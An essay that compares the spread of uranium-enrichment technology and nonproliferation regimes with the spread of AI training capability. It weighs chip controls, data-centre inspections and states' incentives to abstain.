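Centrifuge plants are also much harder to find. Wood and colleagues point out that one uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant kitchen or similar business, so infrared cameras can't detect it, and the building can look like any other factory. Very little gas escapes because most of the pipes are below atmospheric pressure. Inspectors could detect the leaks only within a few kilometres, which is of little use unless they already know where to look.

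Better algorithms similarly make AI training cheaper and harder to detect. The history of the centrifuge also shows that the leading state may not be the one that finds the better method. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) recounts that the United States initially led in centrifuge design but abandoned it during the Manhattan Project, and later learned from its spies that the Soviet Union had made important advances. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, had developed a reliable bearing there. After his release in 1956, he repeated the work at the University of Virginia, which improved both American and European centrifuges.

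### How centrifuges spread despite controls

American officials saw the danger early. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). A few years later, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged in a now-declassified report that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build (National Security Archive, 2012).

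Kemp examined about twenty national centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and worked out what a basic machine requires. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Most of the programmes he studied needed little help. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen of twenty that built enrichment plants without outside assistance, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

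The design hardly changed in that time, but states had become better at engineering, and tools that were state of the art in the 1950s had become ordinary. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme was still hard, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back.

Other states saved time by getting centrifuge designs through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Khan copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. There he used his European contacts to build the plant that produced the material for the country's first bomb. He later sold old parts and blueprints on the black market. Wood and colleagues report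 that Iran and Libya bought them, while Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and kept its programme secret for more than 15 years. Libya gave up its programme under British and American pressure and let the United States take most of the equipment.

Khan's network is the closest nuclear parallel to the theft of an AI model, but its buyers got much less than a state that steals a model's weights, which can run the model on a few chips the same week. Libya bought designs and parts from the network but still had to build thousands of precise machines and make them work together.

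Researchers disagree about how much outside help matters. Kroenig's statistical study *Importing the Bomb* finds that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology are an important factor in proliferation, which seems to contradict Kemp. Both can be right, because a state that could eventually build centrifuges alone may still be more likely to succeed, or to try at all, if someone sells it the designs. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that Kemp still sees some value in controls, which force a state to spend time solving problems itself and can keep it from building high-performance machines. Chip export controls seem to have a similar effect on China, which makes its own AI chips, but of lower quality and in smaller numbers.

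### Forecasts of many nuclear states

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His warning drew on a secret study by Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

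Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. After India's test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa acquired weapons. South Africa dismantled its six in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

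The forecasters underestimated how far the barrier would fall. The cost of a first enrichment plant probably fell by much more than a factor of five. They were wrong about the number of nuclear states because they assumed that any state that could build the bomb would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability. That was close to true at the time, but it rested on three or four cases, all great powers. Asterisk counts about two dozen countries that now keep some ability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge but have chosen not to build them.

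Current forecasts about AI could repeat this mistake. Forecasters can use a falling cost curve to predict how many states will be able to train a given model, but not how many will want to.

### Why most capable states stopped short

A simple inequality helps to separate the explanations. A state builds a weapon if:

V > K + P

Suppose a state builds a nuclear weapon when V is greater than K + P, where V is the weapon's value to the state, K is the technical difficulty and expense of building it, and P is the political harm from building it, such as lost alliances, sanctions or the risk of attack. If V is 4 and P is 6, the state won't build the weapon even if K falls to zero. If V is 10 and P is 6, the state holds back while K is 8 and builds the weapon once K falls below 4. A fall in K can therefore change the decision only for states where V exceeds P.

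Technical difficulty, K, explains much of the first two decades and perhaps Libya's failure. It can't explain why Italy and Sweden stopped after developing centrifuges. Kemp thinks most such states were satisfied with being able to build weapons if they ever needed them.

Security guarantees reduce V. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. Guarantees are probably the best explanation for why West Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons. They are a less convincing explanation for Sweden, which belonged to no alliance at the time.

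The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, raises P. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did several states with active weapons programmes, and Asterisk compares the early NPT to a picket fence. Almost every state has now joined. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member, although North Korea did so after leaving. This record overstates the treaty's effect, because states that had no interest in the bomb were the most willing to sign.

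Supplier controls raise K. After India's test, exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, but they slowed both countries down. States have also used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025.

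Asterisk suggests that a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than any of these. Leaders who understood what happened at Hiroshima often looked for security by other means, and regional treaties let neighbours assure one another that none of them was arming. Jenkins makes a similar point about the NPT, whose members do not want an arms race with their neighbours. A norm is hard to measure, though, and most states that observe this one have other reasons to abstain.

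Several researchers have tried to separate these causes statistically. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) examine separately whether a state has a weapons programme and whether it possesses weapons, since a factor may lead states to start a programme without helping them finish it. Security threats and technical capability both make a programme more likely. Threats, economic strength and domestic politics help explain which states end up with weapons. NPT members are less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke do not find that the treaty has reduced proliferation worldwide.

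In a later review, Gartzke and Kroenig describe studies which find that security guarantees reduce a state's incentive to arm. They also cite Brown and Kaplow's finding that the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes, which help states with civilian nuclear technology, make proliferation more likely. All of these statistics rest on very few cases, since only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. They are enough to reject the claim that capability alone determines whether a state builds these weapons, but not to rank the other causes with much confidence.

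### Uranium and AI chips compared

In the usual comparison, an AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium. Both production chains are long and expensive, and a state can use the output of either for good or harm. The table compares the two chains on the features that matter most for control.

| Feature | Uranium enrichment | AI training |
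|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | A single leading supplier for several steps in making advanced chips |
| Visibility | Radioactive material, which sensors and swabs can detect, but plants that are easy to hide | Chips that give off no telltale radiation, and data centres that are visible from space only if they are large |
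| Civilian use | Mainly nuclear power, which needs much lower enrichment than weapons | Almost every industry, with the same chips and often the same models |
| Copying the end product | Impossible, since every bomb needs its own material | Almost free |
| Pace of improvement | One large step, then a basic design that hardly changed | At least a threefold fall each year in the compute that a fixed capability needs |

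AI chips are currently easier to withhold than centrifuge parts because their production depends on fewer suppliers. A government that wants to restrict a centrifuge component may have to persuade dozens of manufacturers, but only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce chips.

AI projects are harder to detect than nuclear ones in some ways and easier in others. Customs officers can detect uranium at a border because it is radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of it years later by swabbing surfaces. AI chips look like any other electronics in a shipment, and a finished training run leaves no residue on the building. But a large data centre is far easier to see than a centrifuge plant. In that respect, AI today is closer to uranium enrichment in the era of gaseous diffusion, when the important projects were enormous.

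Centrifuges, like AI chips, have both civilian and military uses. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that the same machines produce reactor fuel and weapons material, and that a plant sized for a single power station could make enough for about twenty bombs a year. Wood and colleagues estimate that such a plant could switch from one to the other in days, before other governments had time to react. An operator can switch AI chips between permitted and forbidden work even faster. Nuclear inspectors' main advantage is that they can measure the product. Uranium at 90 per cent enrichment has almost no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a weapons programme, while no similar measurement separates a dangerous AI model from a useful one.

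The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. Knowledge of bomb design spread widely without producing many bombs, because anyone who had it still needed fissile material. A published AI model already contains the result of training, the expensive step, so publishing one is like letting every other state download enriched uranium.

The pace also differs greatly. The move from diffusion to centrifuges took roughly two decades and cut power use per square metre about sixtyfold. If the compute needed for an AI capability falls threefold a year, it will fall sixtyfold in under four years and then keep falling. Governments had about thirty years to build nuclear institutions while the technology changed little.

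### What critics and defenders make of the comparison

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on physical inputs that few states control, but argue that the important similarities end there. The line between peaceful and military work is fairly clear in nuclear programmes, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Governments also have no monopoly on AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

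Such agreements would mostly regulate behaviour instead of possession. The United States and China can't stop each other from developing cyberweapons, but in 2015 their presidents pledged not to use them to steal intellectual property. An agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea restricts dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves, so it has survived changes in naval technology. Klyman and Piliero suggest that states could similarly notify one another of large training runs. They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union a type of electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

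Rules on behaviour hold up better than limits on access as technology spreads, but they work only for actors that care about their reputation or fear retaliation. A pledge between presidents does not restrain a private group that has downloaded a model. To address that danger, governments have to limit access, find the users or prepare defences, and only limiting access resembles nonproliferation.

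AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear power, which supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. It also argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips get smuggled, China will learn to make better ones, and more efficient algorithms reduce the need for them. It recommends relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, like those for medicines and aviation.

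The claim about inputs overstates how well nuclear inputs can be controlled. By Kemp's account, most states have been able to make enriched uranium without controlled imports since about the 1980s, so nonproliferation has lasted for decades without an input that states could truly be denied. The claim also overstates how hard chips are to control, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China involves only about 3 per cent of the world's compute. For a fixed level of AI capability, however, the claim becomes stronger each year.

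The article's best point is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, while AI is useful at every level of performance. A treaty can prohibit states from crossing the clear line between having no nuclear weapon and having one. A limit on AI has to be set somewhere along a continuous range of performance, and every state just below the limit gains something by exceeding it. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might create a sharp line if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

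Hendrycks and colleagues defend the comparison by narrowing what they ask of it. They do not expect nonproliferation to restrain the great powers, which in their scheme deter each other with threats of sabotage. Its purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, an aim that the United States and China share. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium:

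- sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, though buyers with a good record could simply report each move;
- officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that declared chips were still there;
- officials would verify the scrapping of obsolete chips so that nobody could quietly resell them;
- chips would check their own surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampered with them.

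Control could in one respect be better than in the nuclear case, because uranium has no equivalent to a chip that locks itself. The proposal would also require companies to protect model weights from theft and models to refuse harmful requests.

This narrower aim answers much of the criticism, since it requires no general ban on AI and leaves most civilian users alone. Its weakness is that it assumes small actors need many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare compute to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between compute and capability. That correlation holds across models at a given state of knowledge, but as algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute, whereas a bomb of a given design doesn't need less uranium each year. They also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is true only of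 large ones. A chip register also can't stop a model from spreading once its weights are public.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states verified nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, it looks at the verification methods, how often they missed a violation, and what made them hard to negotiate.

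Nonproliferation inspections work like an audit. Each state declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, weigh it and test samples. They put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it every time. For the most sensitive material, they take enough random samples to have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. In 2022 the agency's verification budget was about $150 million, roughly the price of one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

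Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under full NPT safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and inspectors did not notice. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

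Baker traces this gap to the negotiations. Experts say that the negotiators had no good methods for finding secret sites, expected intelligence agencies to find them and thought far-reaching inspections politically impossible. The negotiators also believed that most states would find it too difficult to build a complete production chain of their own, so they designed the inspections around a barrier that later fell.

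After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places and lets them take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under the protocol. But the record is short, and the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

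The nuclear experience thus supports the view that monitors of AI will miss unknown facilities long before they lose control of known ones. It also supports some optimism about known ones. Governments may hesitate to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missile bases were. States accepted escorts, covers over sensitive equipment and cameras without live feeds as adequate protection for their secrets. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only training on very large numbers of specialised chips.

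His conclusion holds only if engineers first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. States also need to set up an early, incomplete inspection system whose powers they can expand quickly, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. American and Soviet inspectors, for example, visited medium-range missile sites before the two governments gave them access to long-range ones.

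Starting early matters even more for AI than the nuclear record suggests. About six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the first Additional Protocols, and many states took much longer to join. In six years, better algorithms could shrink a large AI project to well below the size satellites can reliably detect, so if governments repair a monitoring system only after it fails, the repair would probably come too late.

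### Whether states have reasons to abstain from AI

The nuclear record suggests that a barrier can fall a long way without a rush of entrants if the states that become capable have good reasons to abstain. For AI, most of those reasons are missing or much weaker.

V is much larger for advanced AI than for nuclear weapons. A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses a deterrent, and may lose very little if it has a strong ally, whereas one that gives up advanced AI may lose medical research, productivity and tax revenue as well as military strength. P is small because no treaty forbids states from training powerful models, governments compete to attract data centres, and AI hasn't caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would turn public opinion against owning it. As K falls, a larger share of capable states is therefore likely to build advanced AI than built the bomb.

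An alliance can replace some of the benefits of a national AI programme, but it requires sharing more technology than a nuclear guarantee does. American protection works for Japan even though Japan has no nuclear weapons. To replace an ally's AI programme, the United States would have to keep giving it access to good models and enough chips to run them as the technology improved.

The market for reactor fuel suggests that states may also hold back from building a technology because they can buy what they need. Most countries with nuclear power are satisfied with buying enriched uranium abroad, although independence would be fairly cheap. Wood and colleagues calculate that if enriching uranium at a national plant cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. Developing frontier AI independently costs tens of billions of dollars, so the case for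 buying is stronger. For this reason, many states will probably never train a frontier model, regardless of treaties.

That kind of restraint lasts only while buyers trust their suppliers. Wood and colleagues remark that no state has yet supplied nuclear fuel to one of its enemies. A government that expects to lose access to foreign models or chips has a reason to build its own, as China is doing. Denial can also make a technology more attractive. In the Middle East, centrifuges became a symbol of power partly because outsiders tried so hard to stop their spread, and the governments of Pakistan and Iran won public support by defying those efforts.

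The nuclear bargain promised states that renounced weapons help with civilian nuclear power and eventual disarmament by the nuclear states. Many came to see the arrangement as unfair when the help proved disappointing and the nuclear states kept their weapons. An AI agreement could make a more attractive offer, since access to models and compute is worth more to most countries than a reactor. Belfield's plan offers such a bargain by letting only states with certified oversight import advanced chips. But the states with the best AI would have to accept some limits themselves, or the others would soon regard the agreement as a cartel.

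Abstention seems most plausible for specific abilities with little civilian value. A government gives up almost nothing if its developers remove a model's ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon, so even a modest political penalty for keeping that ability could be enough. Leaders might also refrain from rushing to build superintelligence if they feared losing control of it, because V would then be low or negative. But they would have to believe in the danger before it happened, whereas the nuclear norm grew out of photographs of destroyed cities.

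Restraint by governments would not cover private actors. Only states have built nuclear weapons, so persuading a few dozen capable governments was enough to limit their spread. Suppose 30 states could build some dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one builds it that year is 14 per cent. If 500 companies and other groups could build it, each with the same independent chance, the figure would be 92 per cent.
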